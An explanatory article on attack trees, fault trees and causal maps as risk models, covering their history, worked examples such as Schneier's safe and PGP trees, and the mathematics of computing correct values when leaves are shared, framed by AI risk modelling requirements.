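# Attack trees and causal maps as risk models, and their limits for AI risk

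## What is a risk model, and where do attack trees and causal maps come from?

Attack trees and causal maps are diagrams for working out how harm could happen. An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal, such as entry to a locked building, and breaks it into the steps that would achieve it. In a causal map, an arrow from one factor to another means that the first influences the second. Security engineers derived the attack tree from the fault tree, which safety engineers had used since the 1960s to study accidents. Causal maps developed separately, in the study of feedback, politics and organisations. Researchers now use both to think about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

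Part of the reason is that the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to carry out systemic risk modelling with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that the Code does not define "state of the art" and that the field has not agreed on a meaning. Developers who want to comply therefore have to choose a type of risk model, and attack trees and causal maps are among the candidates.

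### From a list of dangers to a diagram

A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as a tank of chlorine or an AI system's ability to find flaws in software. Harm is damage to people, property or anything else worth protecting. Likelihood is the chance that something happens. *Risk management* (2021), Standards Malaysia's edition of the international standard IEC 31010, uses "likelihood" for verbal judgements such as "unlikely" as well as for numbers, but "probability" only for a number between 0 and 1.

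A risk model is a structured account of how a hazard leads to harm, with or without numbers. Jackson and colleagues divide risk modeling into scenario building, which traces the causal path from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to that path. Diagrams mainly help with scenario building, though some also show how to calculate the estimate.

The simplest way to write down risks is a list. Suppose a plant's cooling depends on two pumps, either of which is enough, and on one power supply that drives both. Whenever the plant needs cooling, each pump has a 0.01 chance of being out of order and the power supply has a 0.001 chance of being down. A list sorted by likelihood puts the pumps at the top. It doesn't show that one broken pump does no damage on its own while a power failure stops both, so a manager who works from it will make the mistake of spending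 money on the pumps first.

A diagram can hold that information in nodes and arrows. A node stands for an event, a goal, an action or some other factor, and an arrow joins two nodes. A tree is a diagram with a single top node, the root, in which every other node hangs from exactly one parent. Nodes with nothing below them are leaves. In an acyclic graph, a node may hang from several parents, but no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. A tree can easily become an acyclic graph. An analyst might write "no power" under each of the two pumps, then notice that both nodes are the same event and merge them, which gives "no power" two parents.

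If a path does return to its start, the diagram contains a feedback loop. Breakdowns at the plant mean overtime for the maintenance crew, overtime makes the crew tired, and a tired crew makes mistakes that cause more breakdowns. This loop is reinforcing because it amplifies any change that starts it. A balancing loop counteracts the change, as when managers respond to a run of breakdowns by ordering more inspections.

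Loops also make a diagram harder for a computer to analyze. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, surveyed security diagrams built on directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), which have no loops. They report that the running time of most methods grows in proportion to the number of nodes on a tree. On an acyclic graph with shared nodes, it can in theory grow exponentially, though they consider the running time acceptable in practice. Models based on general graphs with loops commonly run into state-space explosion, where the number of situations a program has to examine becomes unmanageably large.

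### The fault tree and the event tree

A fault tree traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that would cause it. The analyst writes the event at the root, identifies its immediate causes, then does the same for each cause, and stops when further detail would not be useful. An AND node occurs only if all its children occur, and an OR node occurs if at least one of them does.

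For the plant, the root is the loss of cooling. It is an OR node with two children, "no power" and "both pumps out of order", and "both pumps out of order" is an AND node with one leaf for each pump. With A and B for the pump failures and P for the power failure, the whole tree comes to one line of logic:

loss of cooling = (A AND B) OR P

The probability is calculated from the bottom up. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both are out of order is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the two branches of the OR node are also independent, its probability is one minus the chance that neither occurs: 1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.001) = 0.0010999, or about 0.0011. Adding the two branches' probabilities gives practically the same answer, because the chance that both occur is only one in ten million.

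The analyst can also use the tree to find minimal cut sets, which are sets of leaves that together cause the root event but would not if any leaf were removed. This tree has two, {A, B} and {P}. The set {A, P} would also stop the cooling, but it is not minimal because P is enough without A. Since {P} has only one member, the power supply is a single point of failure, and the analyst can see this before putting in any numbers.

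The power supply accounts for 0.001 of the 0.0011, or about 91 per cent, so the list had the priorities in the wrong order. Halving the failure probability of each pump lowers the total only to 0.001025, and adding a third pump lowers it only to about 0.001. Adding a second power supply, as reliable as the first and independent of it, lowers the total to about 0.0001.

All this depends on the tree being complete. For a fault tree with numbers, Standards Malaysia requires that the children of an AND node be both necessary and sufficient for it, and that the children of an OR node cover every possible cause. Sometimes the analyst cannot tell whether the tree includes all the important paths, such as every ignition source for a fire, and then nobody can calculate the probability of the root. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 for the two pumps is also right only if nothing breaks both at once. A flood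 in the pump room would need its own leaf, just as the power supply has one. Even a complete tree treats each event as either a success or a failure, and it leaves out dependencies in time.

An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from a starting event to its possible outcomes, and usually branches on whether each safeguard works. Suppose that loss of cooling damages the plant only if the emergency shutdown also fails, which happens one time in 100. The damaging path then has a probability of 0.0011 × 0.01 = 0.000011. But if the shutdown and the pumps share a power supply, every power failure leads straight to damage, and the true probability is about 0.001, some 90 times higher. Standards Malaysia warns that overlooking shared components or utilities in this way makes estimates too optimistic. Event trees can also represent timing and domino effects, which are awkward to put into a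 fault tree.

### Where the two diagrams come from

According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories developed fault trees around 1961 for the US Air Force, to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing, whose engineers later applied the technique to Minuteman, dates its conception to 1962. One date may refer to the start of the work and the other to its completion.

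The first large-scale use was in civil nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, whose analysts combined fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. They broke the failure into observable events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities according to the logic of the diagrams. Jackson and colleagues single out this study as an inspiration for their own work on AI, but they doubt that its method can be applied to AI without much adaptation.

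Security engineers kept the form of the fault tree but used it to model deliberate attacks. In 1991 Jonathan Weiss, also of Bell Laboratories, introduced threat logic trees, which Kordy and colleagues describe as the first graphical technique for modelling attacks. The root of his example was the goal of obtaining administrator privileges on a Unix computer. Below it were alternatives such as reaching the system console, guessing a password and corrupting the administrator. The leaves of his tree were deliberate actions, whereas those of a fault tree are mostly accidental failures. Edward Amoroso described similar trees in a 1994 textbook, and by 2012 Kordy and colleagues had counted more than 30 approaches, most of them extensions of Weiss's model.

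The name "attack tree" is a little younger, and writers disagree about whom to credit. Kordy and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper by Chris Salter and others. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, credit the security researcher Bruce Schneier, whose 1999 article is best known for its example of opening a safe. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because Schneier co-wrote the 1998 paper with three others. Two of them worked for the US National Security Agency, which also sponsored the working group behind the paper. *Attack Tree Origins*, a web page from Amenaza Technologies, which sells attack-tree software, uses that connection to place the invention in classified projects in the late 1980s or early 1990s. That is plausible, but hard for an outsider to check. The word "tree" is slightly inaccurate, because the formal definition that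 Oliveira and colleagues use is an acyclic graph with a root, whose branches may share nodes.

Causal maps come from the social sciences. In a 1963 article, Magoroh Maruyama argued that reinforcing loops, in which feedback amplifies change, deserve as much attention as balancing loops because they explain how a small initial difference can grow into a large one. Earlier work on control systems had dealt mostly with balancing loops, such as a thermostat's.

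The political scientist Robert Axelrod edited *Structure of Decision* (1976), whose contributors picked out claims about causes and effects from policymakers' statements and drew them as points and arrows. Axelrod called these drawings cognitive maps. They show what a person believes about causes, which may differ from how the world works. The maps in the book contained remarkably few loops.

The management researchers Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann later turned mapping into a group activity for members of an organisation, and risk managers know the method in this form. Standards Malaysia describes causal mapping as a way to capture individual perceptions in a diagram, typically in a workshop with people from different disciplines. Ackermann is an author of both works the text recommends for further reading, and Eden of one.

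### Their place in IEC 31010

IEC 31010 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) catalogue of techniques for assessing risk. Its second edition, *Risk management* (2019), groups the techniques by their main use. It lists fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks (acyclic graphs with probabilities attached to the nodes) under "understanding consequences and likelihood", and causal mapping under "analysing dependencies and interactions".

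The catalogue has no entry for attack trees. This doesn't necessarily mean they are a poor method, since the catalogue is not presented as complete, and most of what it contains on fault trees also applies to the logic of attack trees. Fault trees do have more official recognition. The committee's web page, IEC's *Risk assessment standards*, lists a separate standard for them and another for event trees.

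The techniques also differ in how much data they need. To compute the probability of a fault tree's root, the analyst needs failure data for every leaf, so Standards Malaysia rates the data needs of a quantitative fault tree as high. A causal map needs less data but produces no numbers, so anyone who wants numbers has to transfer its content to another kind of model.

Attack trees and causal maps are less suited to unfamiliar problems. The catalogue's techniques are most useful when complexity is moderate and some information is available. For very novel or complex issues, the catalogue says conventional techniques "might not be useful or meaningful" and recommends combining several to gain a partial understanding. Advanced AI is arguably one of these issues.

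The two headings in the catalogue reflect the diagrams' different purposes. A tree breaks down one outcome. The analyst chooses that outcome in advance, such as a plant's loss of cooling, and includes only what helps to cause it. A causal map relates many factors, and none of them has to be the root. A map of the same plant could include breakdowns, crew fatigue, the maintenance budget and inspections, with arrows that lead from an effect back to its causes.

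## How is an attack tree built and read?

An analyst builds an attack tree from the root down, then calculates its values from the leaves up. Schneier explained both steps in a magazine article, *Attack Trees* (1999), using a safe and an e-mail program as examples. He had described the method in a US patent, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (1998). He applied for the patent in December 1996 and its text uses the term "attack tree", so the term is probably older than the 1998 paper to which Kordy and colleagues trace it.

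### Choosing a goal and filling in the branches

The analyst starts by choosing a goal for the attacker, and each goal has its own tree. For example, reading a colleague's encrypted e-mail and forging the colleague's signature are separate goals, though their trees may share branches.

The goal has to be something the attacker wants, which isn't always the harm the defender fears. *Attack Tree-based Threat Risk Analysis* (Ingoldsby, 2009) gives the example of a mugger who wants money and injures the victim as a side effect. An analyst who put the injury at the root would look for people with a grudge against the victim and miss those who want money.

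Next, the analyst lists every way they can think of to reach the goal and makes each one a child of the root. Each child is now a smaller goal, so the analyst repeats the process for it and continues down the tree. Then somebody else looks at the tree and adds whatever is missing. Schneier expects several rounds of this, possibly over several months.

The leaves also need values, such as a cost or "possible" or "impossible", and finding them takes research. In an example from Schneier's patent, the analyst wants to know whether a thief could find a safe's combination written down. The analyst marks the leaf "impossible" because the procedure manual forbids staff to write the combination down, but should change it to "possible" if interviews reveal that some of them keep it in their desks anyway. The analyst also has to revisit the values as attacks get easier.

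### Opening a safe

In Schneier's example, the goal is to open a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or get the installer to fit the safe badly so that it opens easily. To learn the combination, the attacker can find it written down or get it from someone who knows it, by bribery, blackmail, threats or eavesdropping.

Eavesdropping is the tree's only AND node. It succeeds only if the attacker listens to a conversation and also gets someone to state the combination during it. All the other nodes with children are OR nodes.

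The simplest calculation uses only "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if at least one child is, and an AND node is possible only if all its children are. In the patent, eavesdropping is an AND node, and it is impossible because the attacker can listen but can't get someone to state the combination. In the 1999 article, bribery is possible, which makes "get it from someone who knows it" possible, and in turn "learn the combination" and the root. Cutting the safe open is the only other possible attack, so the defender can concentrate on these two.

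This calculation treats a cheap attack and a ruinously expensive one alike, as long as both are possible. Costs are more informative, and the rules for them are short:

cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest child

cost of an AND node = the sum of its children's costs

An attacker needs only one child of an OR node and will presumably choose the cheapest, but has to pay for every child of an AND node. The full tree below uses costs that Schneier made up for illustration. The costs of bribery and threats follow from the text of his article. The rest come from the patent, where a bribe costs $60,000 and a threat $20,000, the reverse of the article's figures.

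- **Open the safe (OR): $10,000**
  - Learn the combination (OR): $20,000
    - Find it written down: $75,000
    - Get it from someone who knows it (OR): $20,000
      - Bribe the person: $20,000
      - Blackmail the person: $100,000
      - Threaten the person: $60,000
      - Eavesdrop (AND): $60,000
        - Listen to the conversation: $20,000 (special equipment)
        - Get someone to state the combination: $40,000
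  - Pick the lock: $30,000 (special equipment)
  - Cut the safe open: $10,000 (special equipment)
  - Get the installer to fit it badly: $100,000

The analyst works from the bottom of the tree up. Eavesdropping costs $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000. The cheapest way to get the combination from someone who knows it is a bribe, at $20,000. Finding it written down costs $75,000, so the cost of learning the combination is also $20,000. At the root, the analyst compares that $20,000 with $30,000 for picking the lock, $10,000 for cutting and $100,000 for the bad installation. Cutting is the cheapest, so the root's value is $10,000.

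The tree contains eight minimal attacks, which correspond to the minimal cut sets of a fault tree. Seven consist of a single leaf, and the eighth, eavesdropping, consists of two. If the contents of the safe are worth $100,000, a thief gains nothing by spending that much to steal them. This rules out blackmail and the bad installation and leaves six attacks.

Time follows the same rules as cost if the attacker takes the steps one after another. Probabilities follow different rules, and at an AND node with independent children the analyst multiplies the children's probabilities. The patent gives a 60 per cent chance of success for listening and 20 per cent for getting someone to state the combination, so eavesdropping has a 12 per cent chance of success.

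The patent recommends adding the probabilities at an OR node, but this is wrong when they are large. It gives picking the lock a 70 per cent chance of success and cutting it an 80 per cent chance, which add up to 150 per cent. If a thief tries both and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 per cent (1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94).

The analyst also has to decide whether the probability is the chance that someone tries an attack or the chance that the attack succeeds if tried. The patent uses separate trees for the two.

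### What a countermeasure achieves

An analyst can combine two kinds of value, for example to find the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment. The easiest way is to give every leaf that needs such equipment an infinite cost and apply the usual rules. This rules out cutting and lock-picking. It also rules out eavesdropping, because one infinite cost makes the whole sum infinite. Five attacks remain, and the cheapest is the $20,000 bribe.

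Schneier then tries out a countermeasure. The owner pays the person who knows the combination a higher salary, which makes that person harder to bribe and raises the price of a bribe from $20,000 to $80,000. The cheapest attack is then to use threats, which would cost the thief $60,000 (Schneier supposes that the money would go on hiring thugs). The cost of the cheapest attack therefore rises by only $40,000, and raising the price of a bribe to $60,000 would have had the same effect.

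The higher salary does nothing against a thief with cutting gear, who can still open the safe for $10,000 without a bribe. A countermeasure raises the value of the root only if it affects the cheapest attack, and then only up to the cost of the next cheapest. This assumes that attackers notice the change and switch to another plan.

### Matching the values to an attacker

Schneier wants analysts to combine the tree with a description of the attacker's money, skill, access and willingness to take risks, because the same safe is less secure against a thief with cutting gear than against one without it. Organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison. Terrorists may be willing to die. Bored graduate students who study a system's security will usually stay within the law, so a defender who worries only about them can ignore bribery and blackmail.

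The safe's cheapest attack changes a good deal from one attacker to another:

| Attacker | Cheapest attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | Cut the safe open | $10,000 |
| No special equipment | Bribe someone who knows the combination | $20,000 |
| No special equipment; will not bribe, blackmail or threaten | Find the combination written down | $75,000 |
| The same, with only $50,000 to spend | None | – |

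The profile can also change the value of a leaf. Finding the combination written down costs $75,000 in the tree, but a cleaner who is alone in the office every night might do it for nothing. Each cost is specific to an attacker, so if an analyst fills in the leaves with different people in mind, the total will apply to none of them.

Profiles also help defenders save money. In *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology*, Salter, Saydjari and colleagues (1998) describe adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance of risk. They compare these traits with what each attack requires, and consider countermeasures only for attacks that fit an adversary's resources and objectives.

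Ingoldsby adds motive. An attack can succeed only if the defender's system has a weakness and the attacker has the means to exploit it and expects some benefit. He imagines two technically identical computer systems, one holding the plans for an advanced weapon and the other a pizzeria's recipe. The same attacks would work on both, but the two systems would attract very different attackers. The defender therefore can't estimate the likelihood of an attack from the technology alone.

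### An e-mail program and the length of its keys

Schneier's larger example is PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that encrypts e-mail. PGP stores the recipient's private key in encrypted form on the recipient's computer and unlocks it with a passphrase. It used two encryption algorithms, RSA and IDEA. Longer keys are harder to break, and users argued about whether RSA keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long.

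The root of the tree is "read a message encrypted with PGP". One branch is to break RSA. Others are to watch the computer's memory while the program runs, to copy the stored private key and then guess or steal the passphrase, or to trick the sender into using a key the attacker already has.

The patent puts illustrative costs on all of these. Breaking RSA costs $100 million. Copying the private key costs $10,000 and guessing the passphrase $20,000, and because the attacker needs both, this branch costs $30,000. Monitoring the memory of the user's computer costs only $20,000. (The patent prints $25,000 at the root, but its own rule gives $20,000.)

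With these figures, breaking the encryption costs 5,000 times as much as the cheapest attack. Doubling the key length would raise the cost of the $100 million branch but leave the root at $20,000. Key length would matter only after the defender had blocked every attack that costs less than $100 million, and the most expensive of those costs $120,000. Schneier compares using a longer key to planting a huge stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence all the way round would do more good.

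The conclusion would be the same even if the figures were wrong by a factor of 100, but it depends on who the attacker is. If the attacker can use only non-intrusive methods, which exclude touching anyone's computer or tricking anyone, the patent's cheapest attack costs $100 million and only the strength of the encryption matters. Guessing the passphrase is non-intrusive, but it's useless without the stored key, and every way of getting that key is intrusive.

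The tree also gives the analyst a list of the assumptions behind the system's security. For example, users of PGP may be assuming that nobody can bribe its programmers.

A finished tree can become a branch of a larger one. The patent has a tree for reading a message sent from one Windows computer to another. One way is to intercept the message and decrypt it, and the whole PGP tree fits under "decrypt it". Another is to steal a paper printout from a safe, and the safe tree fits there. Whoever builds the larger tree needs only the value at the root of the safe tree and doesn't have to understand locks. Schneier imagines libraries of such trees for common programs, doors and windows. He notes that a national security agency could let its staff work on one branch without seeing the rest.

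A tree's root value can mislead when passed on alone, because it depends on the attacker. The safe tree's root value is $10,000, but it is $20,000 for a thief without special equipment. Anyone who reuses a tree therefore has to know which attacker its author had in mind, or recalculate the value.

### Finding threats with a tree, and knowing when to stop

Software developers often use trees without numbers to find out what could go wrong. In the textbook chapter *Attack Trees*, which shares its title with Schneier's article, Shostack (2014) advises developers who already have a suitable tree to draw a diagram of their system, then go through the tree and ask at each node whether that problem or a variant of it affects them. Shostack's appendix *Threat Trees* (2014) provides ready-made trees, each as both a diagram and text.

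If no existing tree fits, they have to make their own, which he considers very hard, even for security experts when the tree is for general use. He suggests putting an attacker's goal or a high-impact action at the root and using OR nodes. He suggests that the first level of branches could cover ways to attack, such as gaining physical access, subverting the software or subverting a person. It could also cover when the attack might happen, such as during the product's design, production, distribution or use, or after its disposal.

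The layout of an attack tree affects whether it can be read correctly. Shostack shows an outline for attacking voting equipment whose two main entries are "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access". A reader can't tell whether the attacker needs both or only one, and the defence depends on this, because blocking either is enough only if the attacker needs both.

He also warns against drawing a tree by committee. A team that studied threats to US elections tried to sort them into a tree in a group session, but it didn't work, and individuals had to do it instead. Schneier's advice to show the tree to other people is compatible with this warning if one person or a close-knit team draws the tree and the others add to it afterwards.

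Shostack checks whether a tree is complete by going back to each node and asking whether it could happen another way. He also compares the tree with published attacks or with a checklist such as STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

The University of Toronto's *Sample attack tree* (2025) gives an example in which the attacker's goal is to steal a research dataset. The three main branches are phishing for passwords (labelled spoofing), exploiting out-of-date software (elevation of privilege) and finding files with badly set access permissions (information disclosure). An analyst could then take one of the remaining categories, such as tampering, and ask whether someone could alter the backup settings to send a copy of the data elsewhere. The tree also lists security training, software patches and regular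 reviews of permissions as countermeasures.

If a countermeasure already prevents an attack, Shostack recommends marking the node instead of deleting it. Later readers can then see that someone considered the attack, and a tester can check whether it really is impossible. He also wants each tree to fit on one page. If one doesn't, the analyst can turn its main branches into separate trees.

Shostack asks how analysts know when a tree is finished, but he has no firm answer because nothing determines how many children a node should have. He points out that many branches end in attacks the developers can't prevent. For example, the makers of a word processor can't stop a thief from chilling a computer's memory chips and pulling them out with the data still on them. It seems reasonable to stop developing a branch at that point, but the node should stay in the tree because the attack is still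 possible, no matter whose job it is to prevent it.

Schneier concedes that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack", and adds that analysts get better with practice. He says that his own attack tree for a safe is incomplete. Shostack mentions one missing attack, pouring liquid nitrogen on the metal and hitting it with a hammer. In his book *Secrets and Lies*, Schneier describes an attacker who bypasses the alarms a homeowner has put on the doors and windows.

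Forgetting an attack can only make the cost at the root too high. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, so adding a missing child can lower that cost but never raise it. Even if every leaf cost is right, the $10,000 at the root of the safe tree is only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack. A defender who relies on it may be less secure than they think.

The patent's remedy is to add leaves called "unknown attack" under the OR nodes. An analyst should give these leaves a low cost after a short search for attacks and can raise it after a long one. Suppose an unknown attack on the safe costs $25,000 and needs no special equipment. The higher salary then raises the cost of the cheapest attack without special equipment from $20,000 to only $25,000, instead of $60,000. The $25,000 is a guess that depends more on how hard the analyst has looked than on the safe. Even so,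 including the leaf is arguably more honest than omitting it, which amounts to assuming that the unknown attack is infinitely expensive.

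## When are the numbers computed on an attack tree correct?

The value at the root of an attack tree can be wrong even if every leaf has the right value. The analyst needs rules for combining values that fit the tree's logic, and most rules only work if each leaf appears in one place. Schneier's safe tree meets both conditions, so the $10,000 at its root follows from its leaves. Larger trees often fail the second condition, because one stolen password or bribed employee may help an attacker with several steps.

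### The attacks behind a tree

Schneier explained the calculation through examples but never defined exactly what a tree means. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) defines a tree's meaning as a set of attacks, each of which is a collection of leaves that together achieve the root. The nodes in between help people find the attacks but aren't part of the meaning.

Their example is a tree for getting a free lunch. In one branch, the attacker orders a meal and then leaves without paying, either through the bathroom window or by simply running. An analyst can draw this as an AND node with "order a meal" as one child and an OR node for the two exits as the other. It stands for two attacks:

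{order a meal, climb out of the window} and {order a meal, run}

Somebody else might draw the same attacks as an OR node with two AND nodes below it, one for each exit, and put "order a meal" under both. Mauw and Oostdijk give two rules for converting one such drawing into another. An AND node directly below another AND node can merge with it, and an AND node with an OR node below it can be split into one AND node for each alternative. They prove that two trees stand for the same attacks exactly when these rules, used in either direction, turn one into the other. Applying the rules repeatedly flattens any tree into a list of attacks, and the full free-lunch tree becomes a list of six.

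The value at the root should therefore depend on the list of attacks and not on how somebody happened to draw them.

### Conditions on the rules

To guarantee that the numbers computed on an attack tree are correct, Mauw and Oostdijk place conditions on the rules for combining values at OR and AND nodes. Neither the order nor the grouping of a node's children may change the result. Averaging the difficulty ratings of the steps breaks the grouping condition. If three steps are rated 2, 4 and 6, averaging the last two first gives 3.5 at the top of the tree, while averaging the first two first gives 4.5.

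The remaining condition is that the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, in the way that multiplication distributes over addition. For costs, this means:

a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c)

The equation holds because adding the same amount to two prices doesn't change which is lower. Mathematicians call a pair of rules that meets all these conditions a semiring. The minimum and the sum form a semiring, which is why Schneier's rules for costs are sound. The minimum and the maximum also form one. They give the least skill an attacker needs, since a plan is as hard as its hardest step.

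For example, the computed cost of defence can be wrong. A natural rule is to add costs at an OR node, because the defender has to block every alternative, and to take the minimum at an AND node, because blocking one step is enough. Suppose the restaurant can demand payment in advance for 5, bar the window for 3 or hire a doorman for 4. In the first drawing of the free lunch, the cheapest defence costs min(5, 3 + 4) = 5. In the second, it costs min(5, 3) + min(5, 4) = 7. The correct answer is 5, because payment in advance stops both attacks. The second result is too high because it adds up the cheapest defence against each attack separately.

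The chance that at least one attack works has the same problem. Suppose ordering the meal, climbing out and running each have an independent 0.5 chance of success. In the first drawing, the chance that at least one exit works is 0.75, so the root's value is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, which is correct. In the second, each AND node's value is 0.25, and combining the two as if they were independent gives 0.4375, which is too high because both attacks need the same meal.

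The rule for calculating the total chance of success breaks the conditions, but an analyst can still apply it from the leaves upward, as Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) point out in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*. The result is correct if the leaves are independent and each appears only once. The chance that the single attack most likely to succeed does so meets the conditions, with the maximum at OR nodes and the product at AND nodes, but it is not the total chance. For the thief who tries both to pick the safe's lock and to cut it open, it is 80 per cent, while the total is 94 per cent.

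Schneier also filters trees, for example to find the attacks that a thief with $50,000 can afford. Mauw and Oostdijk show that deleting every node that fails a test doesn't always leave the right attacks. In their example, an attack has three steps that cost 5 each, and two of them are under a node with a total cost of 10. Filtering for attacks that don't cost exactly 10 would delete that node and its two steps, leaving a one-step attack that was never in the tree. That filter is artificial, and a ceiling on cost doesn't cause this problem, because every part of an affordable attack is also affordable.

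### One leaf in two places

Suppose a thief wants to make a payment from a company's account and has to enter the payment and then approve it. A manager's stolen credential does both and costs 10, in thousands of dollars. The thief can also enter the payment through a software flaw for 8 and forge the approval for 7. Working upward from the leaves gives:

- **Make the payment (AND): 15**
  - Enter it (OR): 8
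    - Use the stolen credential: 10
    - Exploit the software flaw: 8
  - Approve it (OR): 7
    - Use the stolen credential: 10
    - Forge the approval: 7

But the thief can buy the credential once for 10 and use it twice. The calculation misses this because it compares costs only among the children of each OR node. The flaw is cheaper than the credential at one node and the forgery is cheaper at the other, so the calculation never compares 10 with 15.

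If the company caps payments at 12, its analyst will conclude that the theft is unprofitable, but the thief would make a profit of 2. The company might also spend money fixing the flaw, even though the fix wouldn't affect the cheapest attack.

Mauw and Oostdijk's definition doesn't prevent this error. They define an attack as a multiset, in which an action can occur more than once, and they count each occurrence. The credential then costs 20 when the thief uses it for both steps, so the right answer is 15. This suits things an attacker has to buy again for every use, such as the help of a guard who wants a new bribe each night, but not a password. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues treat an attack as an ordinary set, in which each leaf counts once, so the answer is 10.

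When the numbers are costs, the figure at the root can be too high but not too low, because it is the cost of a real attack in which some expenses may be counted more than once. Forgetting an attack causes an error in the same direction.

Probabilities can have larger errors. Suppose both branches of an AND node depend on the same event, such as an administrator having reused an old password, and that event has a probability of 0.1. Each branch gets 0.1, and multiplying them gives 0.01. The correct figure is 0.1, because both branches succeed if the event happens. With three such branches, the calculated figure would be 100 times too low. At an OR node, combining the two branches gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, which is too high because the correct figure is still 0.1. In a tree with both kinds of node, the analyst may not be able to tell whether the total is too high or too low.

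Fault-tree analysts had known about shared leaves for decades before security researchers rediscovered the problem. The assumption of independence is still common. For example, *strideSEA* (2025), a method for evaluating the security of a system's design, treats leaves as independent actions when calculating the chance that an attacker compromises an asset. The same error occurs when separate leaves tend to succeed together, as they may when a single AI system helps with every step.

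Some rules still give the correct value when branches share a step. If the credential needs a skill of 4, the flaw 8 and the forgery 7, the usual calculation gives max(min(4, 8), min(4, 7)) = 4, which is correct. It counts the credential twice here too, but the maximum of 4 and 4 is still 4. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the calculation is correct whenever repeating a value changes nothing under either rule and an extra step can never improve an attack's value.

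| Question | OR node | AND node | Correct if no leaf is shared? | Correct if leaves are shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | Minimum | Sum | Yes | Not in general |
| Shortest time, one step after another | Minimum | Sum | Yes | Not in general |
| Shortest time, all steps at once | Minimum | Maximum | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest sufficient skill | Minimum | Maximum | Yes | Yes |
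| Greatest damage from a minimal attack | Maximum | Sum | Yes | Not in general |
| Chance of success of the likeliest attack | Maximum | Product | Yes, with independent leaves | Not in general |
| Chance that at least one attack works | 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) | Product | Yes, with independent leaves | Not in general |

### Exact answers and their price

The most direct remedy is to list the minimal attacks, add up the cost of each with every leaf counted once, and take the cheapest. The payment has two minimal attacks. The credential alone costs 10, and the flaw with the forgery costs 15, so the answer is 10. But the list can become enormous. A goal that requires 20 subgoals, with two separate ways to achieve each, has 2²⁰ minimal attacks, which is more than a million.

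If only a few leaves are shared, the analyst can calculate the total with and without each one. If the thief has bought the credential, both steps are then free and the total is 10. If not, the thief needs the flaw and the forgery, which total 15. The answer is the smaller figure, 10. Each additional shared leaf doubles the number of cases, so three shared leaves need eight calculations and 20 need about a million.

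A binary decision diagram organises these cases more economically. It asks about one leaf at a time, and each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. For the payment, it has three questions:

1. Does the thief have the credential? If yes, the attack succeeds. If no, go to question 2.
2. Does the thief exploit the flaw? If yes, go to question 3. If no, the attack fails.
3. Does the thief forge the approval? If yes, the attack succeeds. If no, it fails.

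The analyst gives success a cost of 0 and failure an infinite cost, then works backwards from the last question with this rule:

cost at a question = min(cost after "no", cost after "yes" + cost of the leaf)

Question 3 gets min(∞, 0 + 7) = 7, question 2 gets min(∞, 7 + 8) = 15, and question 1 gets min(15, 0 + 10) = 10. The credential's cost is never counted twice, because each route through the diagram includes the question about it at most once.

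A similar rule gives the total chance of success. Success now counts as 1 and failure as 0, and each question gets the value p × (value after "yes") + (1 − p) × (value after "no"), where p is the probability of the leaf. The reused password example has one question, so the result is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, which is correct. Antoine Rauzy introduced this kind of calculation for fault trees in 1993. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) covers both the total probability and the semiring rules in a single mathematical theory.

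Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also use the diagram to rank attacks. They treat each attack as a path through it and find the cheapest few with a standard shortest-path method. The two cheapest attacks on the payment cost 10 and 15, so protecting the credential can raise the cost of the theft by at most 5.

The size of these diagrams depends on the order of the questions, and in the worst case it grows exponentially with the number of leaves in the attack tree. Finding the best order is a hard problem, but there are rules of thumb for finding a good one.

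A better method probably can't remove the difficulty altogether. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) showed that computing these values is NP-hard when leaves are shared. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof in the 2022 paper converts a standard hard problem, deciding whether any combination of true and false satisfies a logical formula, into a search for the smallest successful attack. AND and OR nodes alone are enough to make that search hard.

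This result concerns the worst case, and real trees may be much easier. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues expect the diagrams to stay small in practice, because they often do for fault trees and similar problems. They left applying their algorithms to real cases for later work, so their paper doesn't show how large an attack tree an analyst can handle.

If part of the tree connects to the rest only through its top node, the analyst can save work by solving that part separately and replacing it with a single leaf. Schneier's libraries of reusable trees depend on this condition. The analyst can use the value at the root of the safe tree in a larger tree as long as the two trees have no leaf in common. If the larger tree also has a branch for bribing the person who knows the combination, and one bribe would serve both purposes, the root value alone is not enough.

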